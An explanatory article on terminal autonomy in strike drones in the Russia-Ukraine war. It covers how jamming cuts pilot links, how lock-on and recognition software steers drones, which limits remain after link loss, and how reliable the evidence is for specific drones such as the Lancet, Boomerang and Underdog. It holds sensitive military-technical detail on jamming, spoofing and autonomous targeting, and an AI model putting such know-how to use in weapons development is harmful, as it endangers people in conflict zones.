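# Terminal autonomy in strike drones under jamming in the Russia-Ukraine war

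## How jamming cuts a drone off from its pilot, and what can limit it afterwards

Terminal autonomy is onboard software that steers a drone through the last part of its attack without commands from a person. Russia and Ukraine began fitting it to strike drones in 2023, the year after Russia's full-scale invasion, mostly because both armies had learned to jam the radio links that pilots used to fly small explosive drones, which had become one of the main weapons of the war. The software lets a drone finish an attack that would otherwise miss, but it also leaves a weapon in flight that nobody can call back. Depending on the model, the drone may be limited by a target that a person marked beforehand, a boundary on a map, a time limit or a list of permitted objects. For some drones, no public source documents any limit.

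Most of these weapons are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which are small, cheap aircraft that a pilot flies by watching video from the drone's camera. The strike version carries an explosive and blows up with it. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's Australian Army study drawing on 38 interviews, puts Ukrainian output at 4.5 million a year by 2025. At that volume, makers watch the cost of any extra electronics, and cheap radios are easy to jam.

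### What a jammer does to the radio link

Jajcay (2025) describes how an FPV strike works in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*. A former Slovak officer, he spent six months of 2024 and 2025 on a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas. When a request comes in, the team readies a drone with up to 1.5 kilograms of explosive. The pilot, wearing video goggles and often up to 10 kilometres away, flies it over ground he has to know by sight. A navigator, who usually sees video from both the FPV and a reconnaissance drone, guides him. The pilot then finds the target, lines up and dives. In the best conditions, the whole process took about 15 minutes.

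The pilot needs two radio links, one to send commands to the drone and one to receive its camera picture. Many larger drones also need a third radio signal, from navigation satellites, to work out where they are. To keep the price down, Jajcay's drones had no satellite navigation receiver or compass. Jamming would often have made satellite navigation useless anyway.

Jamming is radio noise that drowns out one of these signals. *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian officer, call sign Secret, who compares it to playing something loud over a song, or adding a second rapper at the same speed, so that the listener can no longer follow the words. In spoofing, the jamming crew instead sends a false message that the drone accepts as real. For a time, Secret's unit used a fake reconnection command that made drones disconnect from their pilots and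 fall.

Link loss is the point at which the pilot can no longer see through the drone or control it. A plain FPV then either plummets or carries straight on, according to the Reuters report *Ukraine rushes to create AI-enabled war drones* (Hunder, 2024). Other drones turn back towards the last place where they had a good signal. Secret's crews exploit this by jamming a drone until it turns back, stopping until it comes forward again, and repeating the cycle until it runs out of fuel. A plain drone that has lost its pilot still carries its explosive charge and may hit something nobody chose as a target, so any fair judgement of terminal autonomy has to compare it with that drone.

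### Why the last few hundred metres are the worst

Jammers tend to be next to targets worth hitting. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone makers, describes portable Russian jammers that jam everything within roughly 200 to 300 metres of a valuable piece of equipment. Reuters' *Ukraine's AI drones are now actively deployed in combat* reports that such jammers had spread to trenches and ordinary vehicles by November 2024.

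Radio power falls with the square of the distance, so noise from a jammer 200 metres from the drone arrives 2,500 times stronger than the signal of an equally powerful transmitter 10 kilometres away. The pilot's commands still get through when the drone is farther from the jammer, but they have little chance when it is close.

Even without jamming, the link fails when the drone drops below the radio horizon. The signals travel in roughly straight lines, and as the drone descends, a hill, a row of trees or a building comes between it and the pilot. Jajcay describes a workaround in which the pilot climbs, points the drone at the target and hopes that inertia carries it there after control is lost. This makes the strike much less precise against a doorway or a window. A pilot using terminal autonomy also aims the drone and lets go, but a camera and a small computer then correct the aim.

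A drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour, the speed given by a soldier in Molloy's study, crosses the blind stretch of 200 to 300 metres in 12 to 18 seconds. This is only a rough guide, since a careful pilot will hand over to the software before reaching the jammer's edge. CSIS also describes powerful Russian equipment that disrupts links over much larger areas. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) reports a complaint from the head of a Ukrainian drone company that Russian jammers stood along the front line instead of near the target, which made it hard to hold a connection after launch. A drone that loses its pilot at the front line still has minutes to fly, so the software has to do far more than finish a dive.

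In July 2024, Max Makarchuk, the AI lead at Brave1, a Ukrainian government defence-technology accelerator, told Hunder that most FPV units were hitting their targets 30 to 50 percent of the time. He said that the hit rate could be as low as 10 percent for new pilots, and that rates were still falling. These figures are now out of date, but they describe the problem that jamming caused and that onboard guidance was meant to solve.

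Jajcay's own records fit them fairly well. Of the team's sorties, 43 percent hit the intended target and 31 percent failed because of enemy jamming. About 3 percent more failed because nobody had warned the team that Ukrainian jammers would be on, and at least another 3 percent because of interference from other drones. Including the missions the team declined because it could see they would fail lowers the success rate to between 20 and 30 percent. These figures cover only one team over six months, but they show how much a hit rate can depend on which missions are counted.

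### Ways round the jammer, and what they cost

Pilots can respond to jamming by moving to a frequency that the enemy is not jamming. Molloy reports that FPV radios worked mainly in two bands in 2023 and had spread over a far wider range by 2025, so that covering all of it took many more jammers than either army had along much of the front. Newer digital radios also hop between frequencies. Changing frequencies requires better equipment, and pilots have to keep doing it because the other side follows. Jajcay reports that hopping radios were still rare in mid-2025, and that up to a dozen teams might compete for a handful of channels, sometimes waiting half an hour to take off. A new frequency also does little to restore a signal blocked by a hill.

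A fibre-optic cable replaces the radio link. The drone unreels the glass thread as it flies, and commands and pictures pass along it, where no jammer can reach them. The Ukrainian radio expert Serhiy Beskrestnov documented the first Russian examples in March 2024, according to Molloy, who gives a typical range of 15 to 25 kilometres for January 2026 and cites reports of 40 to 50 since. The spool is heavy, which leaves less room for explosive, and the thread snags. In the woods of the Kursk region, Russian drones had to fly so slowly that Ukrainian soldiers shot them down with shotguns. According to Jajcay, a drone with 10 kilometres of cable cost about twice as much as a radio model of similar range in 2025, and several pilots he knew resisted using them. Nevertheless, Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that fibre-optic models now make up 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National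 Guard uses, up from about a fifth. This matters for recall because a pilot on a cable can watch and steer until the drone hits or the thread breaks, so jamming does not force an army to hand the end of the attack to software.

For longer distances, Ukrainian pilots use Starshield, the military counterpart of SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet service. It allows strikes up to 125 miles (200 kilometres) behind the front, according to Cook (2026), in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*, but it makes the pilots dependent on a service that others can restrict. In October 2026 drones using Starshield could no longer exceed 160 kilometres an hour, which halved the speed of some of Ukraine's most-used models, and two soldiers told Cook in November that the cap was still in place. SpaceX's head, Elon Musk, denied responsibility and said that Starshield was a matter for the US government.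 Banco and Slattery (2026), in *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, cite unnamed sources who trace the order to the White House. Ravid (2026), in *Zelensky says Musk-owned satellite system throttled again*, reported that by mid-November Ukraine's president was complaining of new throttling, which he said SpaceX had blamed on a technical fault.

Onboard guidance needs no link for the last stretch of the flight, and it is cheap. Makarchuk estimated to Hunder that a simple system that locks onto a shape in the camera picture costs about $150 a drone. Software on the drone can also react at once, whereas CSIS mentions signal delays of two to three seconds between drone and pilot, in which time a truck at 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres. Makers claim large gains in hit rate, but for some time the results were patchy. In May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer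 that had been testing the technology for almost two years still described it as "raw", the Institute for the Study of War reports. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates its large-scale use on FPV drones to 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones to 2026, and argues that it has largely solved the problem that Jajcay described. The drawback is that after the link is lost, the pilot cannot see whether the software still has the right object, and can do nothing if it has not.

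### Navigating, recognising, choosing, steering

News stories call all sorts of drones "autonomous" or "AI-powered", so the terms are little guide to what a particular drone can do on its own. CSIS found that Ukraine had no legal definition of autonomy and that its military used "autonomous" more or less interchangeably with "unmanned". The terms can cover at least four separate functions. Navigating means getting from the launch point to the right area, for instance by comparing the camera picture with a stored map. Recognising means identifying an object in the picture as a truck or a tank. Choosing means deciding which object to attack, and steering means flying into it.

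A drone can have any of these without the others. The Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range drone, can fly parts of its route by itself, but CSIS reports that an operator flies most of the final approach. With the VGI-9, a guidance kit for FPV drones, the pilot flies to the area and picks the target, and the software then steers the drone into it. Ukrainian soldiers use "last-mile navigation" to mean this kind of steering, because it begins only after the operator has confirmed the target.

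Target selection is the function that matters most for responsibility. In a machine-selected attack, software chooses the particular object and no person approves that choice. Reports often move from a smaller claim, such as that a drone can navigate without satellites, to the claim that it can select its own targets. Evidence of the first ability is not evidence of the second. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, separates the two, writing that Russia has drones and cruise missiles that navigate without satellites and that some designs can also find, select and strike targets without an operator.

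The line between steering and choosing is blurred because software holds its target in different ways. In the simpler method, the pilot marks a spot in the picture and the software stores the small patch of pixels around it. In each new frame, the software finds the patch that matches best, moves the mark there and turns the drone towards it. This works on any object that stands out from its surroundings, whether a tank or a bush. The lock can slip as the drone closes in, because the patch grows and changes shape, smoke or a branch may cover it, and something beside the target may become the better match. Combat footage from January 2024, described by the Institute for the Study of War, showed a Russian Lancet-3 drone lock onto an armoured vehicle and then veer at the last moment into a pile of debris. The video does not establish the cause, but it is consistent with a slipped lock.

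Object recognition instead uses a neural network that developers train on many pictures of, say, trucks and tanks, until it can mark where such things probably are in a new picture. This makes the lock more reliable, because the software can find the truck again when the smoke clears. The software can also correct the pilot's mark. A Ukrainian drone pilot, call sign Mex, told Pavlov and Hunder (2025), in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, that the guidance system had its own memory of motorcycles, cars and so on. If Mex sets a mark two or three kilometres from a car during the approach, the software adjusts to the car.

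Recognition is convenient, but it makes the pilot's mark less final. Pixel tracking follows whatever the pilot marked, while recognition software uses the mark more as a hint and might settle on the wrong car if two are side by side. A drone that loses sight of a truck may later find a different one. Pavlov and Hunder report no such mistake, and a maker could design against it, but this is where a steering aid begins to choose the target. The software also can't tell from an object's type whose it is or who is inside. Decoys and camouflage cause further errors, and CSIS describes developers repeatedly retraining their networks to keep up with them.

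### Limits that survive link loss

Five kinds of limit can bound a drone in this position.

| Limit | What it means | After link loss |
|---|---|---|
| Operator designation | A person marks the particular object before the software takes over | Holds while the lock stays on that object, but nobody can revise it |
| Search area | The drone may look for and attack targets only within certain ground | Holds if the drone can still work out where it is |
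| Lock timeout | After a set period without a target, the drone must stop attacking | Holds, because the clock is on board |
| Target class | The software attacks only certain types of object | Holds as far as recognition is reliable |
| Override | An operator can cancel the attack | Fails |

Officials tend to gloss over the last row in their assurances. CSIS reports that current Ukrainian practice lets operators override autonomous functions, but it also reports that after the VGI-9 locks on, the pilot can make small corrections "if communication is still available". Override is therefore a safeguard only while the drone has a cable or a working radio link, and terminal autonomy is meant for when it has neither.

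Designation is the strongest of the other four limits, but it becomes less reliable with time. Not much changes around a parked howitzer in 15 seconds, while over several minutes a crew can surrender or an ambulance can pull up. The drone will then carry out an attack that the person who chose the target would now call off.

A drone needs navigation to stay within a search area, and jammers attack navigation too. One kit in the CSIS study, from the company ZIR System, can fly an uploaded mission without communications and locate and attack targets within a specified zone. It can keep to that zone only as accurately as it can estimate its own position. An FPV drone like Jajcay's, which has no navigational aids, could not keep to a zone at all.

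A list of target classes may describe either what the software can recognise or what it is allowed to attack. CSIS writes that ZIR's software can identify tanks, artillery and air defence systems, as well as infantry, minivans and civilian automobiles. Recognising civilian cars is sensible because the software can then avoid them, but if every class on the list were a permitted target, the list would exclude hardly anything on a road. It is also unclear what "stop attacking" means in practice after a timeout, because a drone that gives up its search still has to come down somewhere with its explosive.

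Battery life and range also limit every drone, though neither was chosen as a safeguard. These limits are quite tight for a short-range FPV, and Jajcay found that batteries often died in mid-flight. But the area a drone can reach grows with the square of its remaining range. A drone that can fly another 5 kilometres could come down anywhere in about 79 square kilometres, while one with 50 kilometres left could come down anywhere in about 7,850. Drones can also stretch the time limit by landing. Both Jajcay and Molloy describe fibre-optic drones that land beside a road and wait for a vehicle to pass, for several hours in Jajcay's account. Engineers also keep trying to extend range because customers want it.

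### Where the evidence comes from

Combat video is the most plentiful source and the easiest to read too much into. *Beyond the drone line* (European Security & Defence, 2025) points out that FPV drones are uniquely suited to producing strike footage, which makes them a ready supply of propaganda, and Jajcay says that the spectacular hits on social media are rare exceptions. A more important bias here is that the drone's video travels over the link that jamming cuts, so the strikes that relied most on software are the least likely to be recorded. An executive at NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian maker of guidance software, told Reuters that jamming around valuable targets meant the company could not always confirm hits visually. When a clip does survive, a box around a truck shows that the software had a lock, but the clip seldom shows whether a person or the software put the box there.

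Wreckage is harder to stage, and it can prove that a drone carried a camera and computer suitable for terminal autonomy. It is much weaker evidence of how the software was set on that flight. The Institute for the Study of War relays a description of a Russian drone, seen in May 2025, with a high-resolution camera and a video-processing module, and a report that it needed no operator to authorise a strike. An examiner can check the hardware, but checking the claim about authorisation requires access to the software and its settings, or a witness to its use.

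Manufacturers know their software best, but they are also selling it. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025), which summarises reporting by the technology journalist David Hambling, says developers report high success rates, while a National Guard drone commander had mixed results in field tests. Accounts of the range at which drones can recognise targets also differ. CSIS, drawing on interviews, many of them with manufacturers, gives an average of 1 kilometre in combat, while the manufacturer who called the technology raw told the Institute for the Study of War's source that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. Different cameras may explain some of the gap.

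Ministries see more than any single company and have good reason to keep quiet. Ukrainian officials, for example, declined to tell CSIS how their long-range drones stay in touch with operators on the final approach. When a government says that a human makes every decision to strike, it is stating a policy, which each drone's software may or may not enforce.

Reporters at the front can talk to drone pilots, and Mex's account of a 20-kilometre strike that would have been impossible without the software is valuable for that reason, though Pavlov and Hunder say only that the target "appeared to be" a Russian tank. A pilot knows what he pressed and what he saw before he lost the video, but he usually cannot inspect the code. Such testimony also goes out of date quickly. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale. Thirteen months later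 Axe was describing them as everywhere, and both may well have been right when they wrote.

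## The first lock-on drones, Ukrainian and Russian

In autumn 2023, a Ukrainian manufacturer and several Russian Telegram channels each claimed that their side had a drone that could pick out targets by itself. Most of the drones that reached the front over the next two years still needed a pilot to mark the target, and the software then steered them into it.

### The Saker Scout and the Lancet

Ukraine's defence ministry approved the Saker Scout, a quadcopter from the Ukrainian company Saker, in September 2023. The ministry presented it as a reconnaissance drone, according to Mazurenko's *Ukraine's Armed Forces will use SAKER SCOUT drones with AI* (2023). Its software recognised Russian equipment, even under camouflage, and sent the coordinates to a command post, where people decided what to do. The drone could also scout for FPV teams, who checked each target themselves before attacking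 (DroneXL, 2023).

That October, New Scientist reported that Ukraine was also using the drone to attack autonomously, and called this the first confirmed use of a "killer robot". According to The Decoder, which summarised the report, the Saker Scout could carry 3 kilograms of explosive up to 12 kilometres, and in autonomous mode it attacked objects such as tanks but not people. New Scientist pointed out that the explosions could still kill people without anyone having given the order.

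The word "confirmed" overstated the evidence for autonomous attacks by Saker's drone. Foreign Affairs' *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* traces the claim to Saker's own officials, who spoke of autonomous attacks on a small scale, and The Decoder reports no confirmed casualties. In Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn't*, from February 2024, Stacie Pettyjohn of the Washington think tank CNAS said it was hard to tell what the drone could really do and that she leaned towards scepticism. The company's and the ministry's accounts are compatible, since one drone can have several modes. But the ministry vouched only for the reconnaissance mode, and the evidence for the attacks is the company's own word.

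The Russian claim concerned the Lancet, a ZALA drone that is larger and more expensive than an FPV drone. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russian forces use new drone that autonomously identifies targets* (2023) relays an Institute for the Study of War assessment that Russia had begun using a new version, the Izdeliye-53, on 21 October. The new version reportedly had a targeting system that could tell types of target apart, and was not yet widely used.

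Footage of a strike three days earlier, on what appeared to be a rocket launcher near Toretsk, shows more of what the software did. The operator kept the object inside a large square frame, a green border closed around it, and a message indicated that the drone had acquired the target. The crosshair then stayed on the object until impact. Defence Blog's *Ukraine raises concerns over AI-powered "Lancet" drone* reports the view of the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express that this was probably an ordinary Lancet with new software, and that the software helped with tracking but still relied on an operator. The video therefore supports the claim that the drone locked on to a target, but not that it chose the target itself.

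A downed Russian Lancet that Ukrainian authorities displayed in March 2023 already contained chips from the American firms Nvidia and Xilinx, according to the Kyiv Independent. The chips alone do not show what program they ran.

In February 2024 the journalist David Hambling noticed that the green box and lock message were missing from all the Lancet videos of the previous two weeks or so. He concluded that Russia had released the software too early and withdrawn it. Three experts told Breaking Defense that this was plausible or likely, though one of them, Alexander Kott, formerly chief scientist at the US Army Research Laboratory, doubted that independent confirmation could exist. Breaking Defense also noted that video alone cannot show whether the box was steering the drone or only highlighting the target for its operator. If that is right, the missing box is also poor evidence of a withdrawal,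 because Russia could have changed the display and kept the guidance. However, the Lancet that veered into a pile of debris that January makes a withdrawal easier to believe.

ZALA was advertising the lock again by August 2025. In www1.ru's *Дроны-камикадзе «Ланцет» стали невероятно точными* (2025), the company says that the Lancet stays locked on an object the operator points to, even if the object is moving fast. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* describes automatic detection and identification on the export version of ZALA's Z-16 reconnaissance drone, which works alongside the Lancet. Because the reconnaissance drone does the detecting, a person can check what the software has found before anyone launches a weapon at it.

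### Sternenko's videos and the held-course objection

Target lock came to cheap FPV drones in early 2024, and Russia seems to have been the first to try it in combat. On 6 January Serhiy Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian radio expert, reported intercepting video from a Russian FPV with automatic target acquisition, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine begins using FPV drones with post-target-lock autonomous homing*. Five days later the Russian developer Dmitry Kuzyakin explained the procedure in TASS's *Systems turning FPV drones into homing torpedoes being tested in special op*. The pilot flies to the area by hand, puts a frame over the target and gives a lock command, and the drone attacks on its own. Kuzyakin said Russian forces were still only testing such systems.

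Beskrestnov described one of those tests in Obozrevatel's *Russian army starts using "smart" drones with machine vision in Ukraine* (2024). Near Kherson, jamming stopped a Russian drone that was attacking a boat carrying Ukrainian marines. The Russians then sent a trial model with machine vision, and it hit the boat. The account comes from the Ukrainian side, which lost the boat and had no reason to overstate the drone's performance.

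The first well-known Ukrainian example came in late March 2024, when Serhii Sternenko, an activist who raises money for drones, shared a video from soldiers of the 60th and 63rd Mechanized Brigades. Militarnyi's *FPV drones with autonomous guidance system emerge in Ukraine* describes the guidance system locking onto a target, Russian jamming cutting the link, and the drone flying on to hit the target. Ukrainska Pravda's *Machine VISION* (2024), a sponsored feature, adds that the drone locked onto a tank from a long distance and lost contact a few seconds later.

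In his post, Sternenko also asked for 50 million hryvnias, about $1.28 million, for more than 1,300 drones and further work on the technology, which comes to less than $1,000 a drone. He called this one of the first successful uses in Ukraine and said the technology still needed improvement.

The War Zone's *Automated Terminal Attack Capability Appears To Be Making Its Way Into Ukraine's* called the claims "a bit overblown". The camera that filmed the hit was too far away to show any detail of the attacking drone, and nobody had disclosed the date or place. The tank stood at the edge of a tree line, and a second Sternenko video, from the 46th Airmobile Brigade, showed an attack on a parked car. A simple autopilot that held the drone's last course could have hit either target without tracking it. Kyiv Post wrote that it was not known whether the drone had recognised its target visually or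 used internal navigation.

A strike on a moving target would resolve most of the doubt about whether a drone's lock works. Suppose the link fails 200 metres from a tank moving at 10 km/h. A drone flying at 60 km/h needs 12 seconds to arrive, by which time the tank has moved 33 metres. A drone with a working lock turns to follow the tank, while one that only holds its course misses unless the pilot happened to aim ahead by the right amount.

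Even with a parked tank, distance helps to distinguish tracking from simply holding course. An aim three degrees off at 200 metres misses by about 10 metres, so the farther out the link fails, the less likely a held course is to hit. If the lock came at long distance and the link failed within seconds, as Ukrainska Pravda describes, tracking is the better explanation. But this was a single clip, and fundraisers do not publish footage of misses. Footage from an outside camera showing the drone correcting its course after its video feed was lost would be stronger evidence, as would a hit rate over many flights.

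The difference also affects who gets hit. If the tank drives off and a bus takes its place, a drone holding its course hits the bus, while a tracking drone should follow the tank unless its lock slips.

Better evidence that the technology existed came within months, though it did not concern this strike. In May 2024, according to Militarnyi's *Paratroopers in the Donetsk region got armed with self-guided UAVs*, the 79th Air Assault Brigade showed drones with the same kind of guidance striking Russian troops attacking near Novomykhailivka. That summer the New York Times photographed an employee of the Ukrainian drone maker Vyriy watching through goggles as a drone locked onto a target in a field outside Kyiv. The photo appears in The Star's *The age of killer robots* (2024).

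### The Wild Hornets test

In April 2024 the Wild Hornets, a group of volunteer engineers in Ukraine, published a test of a drone whose software helped the pilot find targets. In "prepare" mode, the software marked people's silhouettes in green on the pilot's screen. When the crosshair was on a silhouette and the drone switched to "tracking", that silhouette turned red. In *Ukraine Tests FPV Drone with Target Detection, Lock-On, and Tracking System*, Militarnyi guessed that selection was mostly automatic and that manual lock was an option. According to Euromaidan Press' *They evolve*, the group later said that the software identifies vehicles and infantry, and that the operator selects one with a button on the remote control.

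This is still operator designation, but the operator does less. A pilot who draws a frame around a shape in the grass must first find it and decide what it is. The Wild Hornets' software finds and labels objects for the pilot to choose from, and the pilot may be less likely to notice something it has missed or mislabelled. A green outline around a person also does not show whether that person is a soldier, is wounded or is trying to surrender. The pilot has to judge that from the video, which is no longer possible once the link is lost.

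### Tyuvik and the Boomerang module

Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a small fixed-wing attack drone, in May 2025. Militarnyi's *Russia Develops Front-Line Mini-Shahed Drone Called Tyuvik*, which relies largely on a Russian Telegram channel, lists a range of up to 30 kilometres, a flight time of about 25 minutes and a payload of roughly 2 kilograms. The drone reportedly reaches the target area by map matching, without satellite navigation or a pilot.

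Accounts of the attack differ. The Institute for the Study of War reports that, according to the developers, the drone strikes on its own after operators have determined the target. www1.ru's *Золотая пуля против танков* (2025) describes the drone as classifying, tracking and engaging the target independently in the last part of the flight. Both could be true if operators choose a place or a type of target beforehand and the software finds the particular vehicle. The attack would then be machine-selected in the sense that matters here. No public source resolves this or gives a search area or lock timeout for the Tyuvik.

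In August 2025 an unnamed defence-industry source described the guidance module of the Boomerang, a Russian FPV drone, in TASS's *Moscow-based specialists develop AI technology making UAVs invulnerable to e-warfare*. The operator locks onto a target, such as an armoured vehicle, and the drone follows it by its contrast with the background. Early versions could lock on from 200 metres and newer ones reportedly from 1 kilometre, about the combat average that CSIS gives for Ukrainian systems.

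The longer range matters because a drone that has to come within 200 metres of its target to lock on may already be inside the range of a portable jammer, and the pilot may lose the picture before getting the chance. Something like this happened to a Russian drone that Ukrainian soldiers recovered in the Kherson region. It had an onboard computer for terminal guidance, but Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Analyze Russian Drone Equipped with MV Tech* reports that jamming brought it down before it could reach its target and lock on. From a kilometre away, the pilot can hand over control well outside the jammer's range, but nobody can correct the drone's course for the rest of the flight, which lasts up to a minute at 60 kilometres an hour instead of 12 seconds.

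TASS's source also says that the operator can refine the strike point during the approach, choosing a tank's track or a particular window, without leaving autonomous mode. This would make the designation more exact and might let the operator correct a mistake, but like an override, it requires a working link to the drone.

Russian praise for the module is probably exaggerated. A soldier in www1.ru's *Russian Fighter* (2025) says it lets one Boomerang replace up to ten ordinary drones, which is possible only if ordinary drones hit no more than one time in ten. There is little doubt that the module exists, because Pryamyi's *Russia has modernized the Boomerang FPV drone* reports that Beskrestnov published photographs of a serial model with a guidance system. By November 2025, Beskrestnov thought automatic target acquisition was becoming standard on Russian drones, according to Espreso (2025).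 Not all of them had it even in May 2026, when TASS's *Boomerang UAV immune to electronic warfare, can fly over 45 km* listed the lock-on Boomerang as one version alongside a fibre-optic one and another with just a thermal camera.

### Was the pilot's mark a rule?

A person picked the target for nearly all these drones. This may have been because someone had decided that a person must, or because the software could not do it.

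For most of them the second explanation fits better. A tracker that follows contrast, like the Boomerang's, does not need to identify a tank, but it has nothing to follow until someone marks a target. Ukrainian software was meant to do more but was poor at making out targets. In Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko's spring 2025 investigation, *Robot war is delayed*, the platoon commander Igor Raikov says the Russians had learned to hide so well that only a person could identify and capture such targets. Brave1, the government accelerator, blamed weak cameras and conceded that operators could not direct the drone at a specific point, such as a vulnerable spot on a tank. One operator thought heavy jamming would stop the drone from getting near the target, and valued the guidance mainly for when hills or the radio horizon blocked the signal. None of them says that regulations were holding the software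 back.

Developers seem to have added functions as fast as they could. More than 40 Ukrainian teams were working on guidance, and the makers of the VGI-9 module complained that many teams were rushing unfinished products to the army. The VGI-9 could fly a drone to a set of coordinates without a pilot, correct its path after locking on to a target, and quickly return it to manual control.

The Wild Hornets' drone is the best evidence that engineers deliberately left target selection to a person. Its software had already detected the people on the screen, but the operator still had to select the target with a button. The engineers may have designed it this way on principle, or because they did not trust the software's labels. But if the company told the truth about the Saker Scout, Ukraine had no rule in 2023 that stopped a drone from attacking without a person's approval, despite what the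 ministry said about command posts.

Russian pilots gave the lock command themselves in 2024, but probably not because a lasting rule required it. Such a rule should have survived better software, yet Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports a July 2026 strike with no human in the loop. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says that nobody has yet fielded complete autonomy from planning to strike, but that Russia is closest, with a drone called the V2U.

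## How long a drone with NORDA's Underdog module flies alone

Underdog is a small guidance module that the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics makes for other companies' drones. A pilot still has to mark the target, but by summer 2025 could do so from 2 kilometres away, five times as far as with the early modules. A drone flying at 20 metres a second, an assumed but realistic speed, takes 100 seconds to cover that distance. If jamming cuts the link just after the pilot marks the target, nobody can correct the attack or call it off in that time.

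### One attack, step by step

The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025), for which C.J. Chivers visited arms makers, test ranges and front-line units over 18 months, describes how a pilot uses the module. The pilot takes off and flies by hand almost all the way. Near the target, he moves a cursor over an object such as a car or a building, and a stabilized close-up appears in the corner of the screen. If he wants the drone to finish the attack by itself, he selects "pixel lock". The screen displays "ENGAGE", crosshairs settle on the middle of the object, and the drone begins its dive, at which point the pilot can take his hands off the controller.

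A person finds the object, looks at an enlarged picture of it and approves the attack. The standard version of the software doesn't suggest targets. The operator spots the object through the camera and places the marker by hand, according to InternetUA's *Українська NORDA Dynamics показала систему оптичної навігації для БПЛА* (2026), which carries a report by the Ukrainian outlet Oboronka.

The last step can be quick. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes video from a Ukrainian drone that Russian forces reportedly intercepted. The article does not name the guidance module, but the procedure is similar to Underdog's. A signal-loss warning appears several times early in the clip. At 56 seconds, a message indicates that the drone is waiting for the pilot to confirm a target, and six seconds later the status changes from "Aim"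 to "Attacking".

If the link had failed for good before that moment, the automatic attack might never have started. Underdog has the same weakness. As with the Russian Boomerang, a longer lock distance helps the pilot mark the target before the drone reaches the jamming.

### A test against a moving car

Chivers watched NORDA test the module one summer afternoon in western Ukraine. The company sent an SUV along the edge of some fields, with a driver who could talk to the team by radio. A test pilot called Janusz sat in a van and flew an unarmed drone up to about 60 metres. With the SUV less than a mile away, he placed the cursor on it, selected pixel lock and lifted his hands from the controller.

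The drone went into a slow dive and within seconds had almost reached the windshield. Janusz took back control and banked away. He repeated the attack from more than 150 metres up and again broke it off at the last moment. For the next half-hour the driver manoeuvred, and the drone, locked onto its target, closed in every time.

This is evidence of tracking, which Sternenko's 2024 video could not provide because the tank in it was parked. Chivers also saw it in person, which makes the account more useful than a company's selection of successful strikes.

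The conditions were easy, though, as The New York Times points out. The vehicles moved slowly in daylight, and no branches or power lines stood in the way. The drone had an unbroken view of the SUV, the only vehicle the software had to follow. Holding a lock on one car in a field is little evidence that the software could do so in a queue of traffic, where a very similar car is always a few metres away.

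Janusz also turned the drone towards his own van, and the software briefly gave him the option to lock on to it before he steered away. This suggests that the basic module checks very little, and nothing described in this account would stop an attack if the pilot put the cursor on the wrong van.

### What 2,000 metres adds

The early modules could steer a drone for the last 400 metres. By summer 2025, with the fifth version of the software, they could do so for the last 2,000 metres. The distance seems to have stayed about the same since then. In November 2026, InternetUA gave a range of up to 2 kilometres for moving targets in good weather.

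Pilots will often have to lock from closer than that. According to CSIS, target-recognition software worked from an average of 1 kilometre away in combat, up from 300 metres, and reached 2 kilometres only in the best conditions. Recognising an object and holding a lock on it are different tasks, but haze, poor light and a cheap camera hamper both.

The table shows how long the drone, flying at 20 metres a second, takes to reach a stationary target, and how far people and cars nearby can move in that time. It assumes people walk at 1.4 metres a second.

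| Lock distance | Time to target | Distance a person walks | Distance a car covers at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 20 seconds | 28 m | 280 m |
| 1,000 m | 50 seconds | 70 m | 690 m |
| 2,000 m | 100 seconds | 140 m | 1,390 m |

At 60 kilometres an hour, the speed a soldier gave in Molloy's study, the longest attack takes two minutes. Chivers reports that small multicopters can reach 70 miles (113 kilometres) an hour, which would cut the time to 64 seconds.

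The pilot's last look remains a fair guide for 20 seconds. If a military truck is standing on an empty road, a car would have to be within 280 metres to reach it before the drone does, and the pilot can probably see that far around the truck. The driver might get out and move 20 or 30 metres away, but little else can change.

With 100 seconds to go, a car almost 1.4 kilometres away can still reach the truck before the drone does. The pilot would need to know about all the traffic within that distance. The area he has to check grows with the square of the time, so it is 25 times as large as with 20 seconds to go, and he would have to check it through a camera he has just pointed at the truck. By the time the drone arrives, the soldiers may also have left the truck, or a family may have come out of a house beside the road.

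A pilot who locks on from farther away leaves the drone to act on his decision for longer, and he also makes that decision from a less detailed picture. At 2,000 metres a truck appears a fifth as wide as at 400 metres and covers a twenty-fifth of the area. The close-up window helps him to see it, but Tkach (2024), in *Automate the operation of drones. How the Ukrainian startup Norda dynamics works*, describes the module's zoom as digital, so it can enlarge only the detail that the camera has already captured.

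These times assume the target isn't driving away. If the truck leaves at 50 kilometres an hour, a drone at 20 metres a second gains only about 6 metres on it each second. A chase that starts 400 metres behind takes 65 seconds instead of 20. From 2,000 metres, it takes almost five and a half minutes and ends 4.5 kilometres down the road from where the pilot marked the truck. By then the drone could have correctly followed the truck into the middle of a village.

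The 2,000-metre limit therefore applies only to where an attack can begin. Neither it nor the pilot's choice of target limits how far the drone may go afterwards. A real lock probably wouldn't hold through such a long chase, since the truck has many chances to pass behind something. But as tracking improves, people can rely less on a lost lock to end the pursuit.

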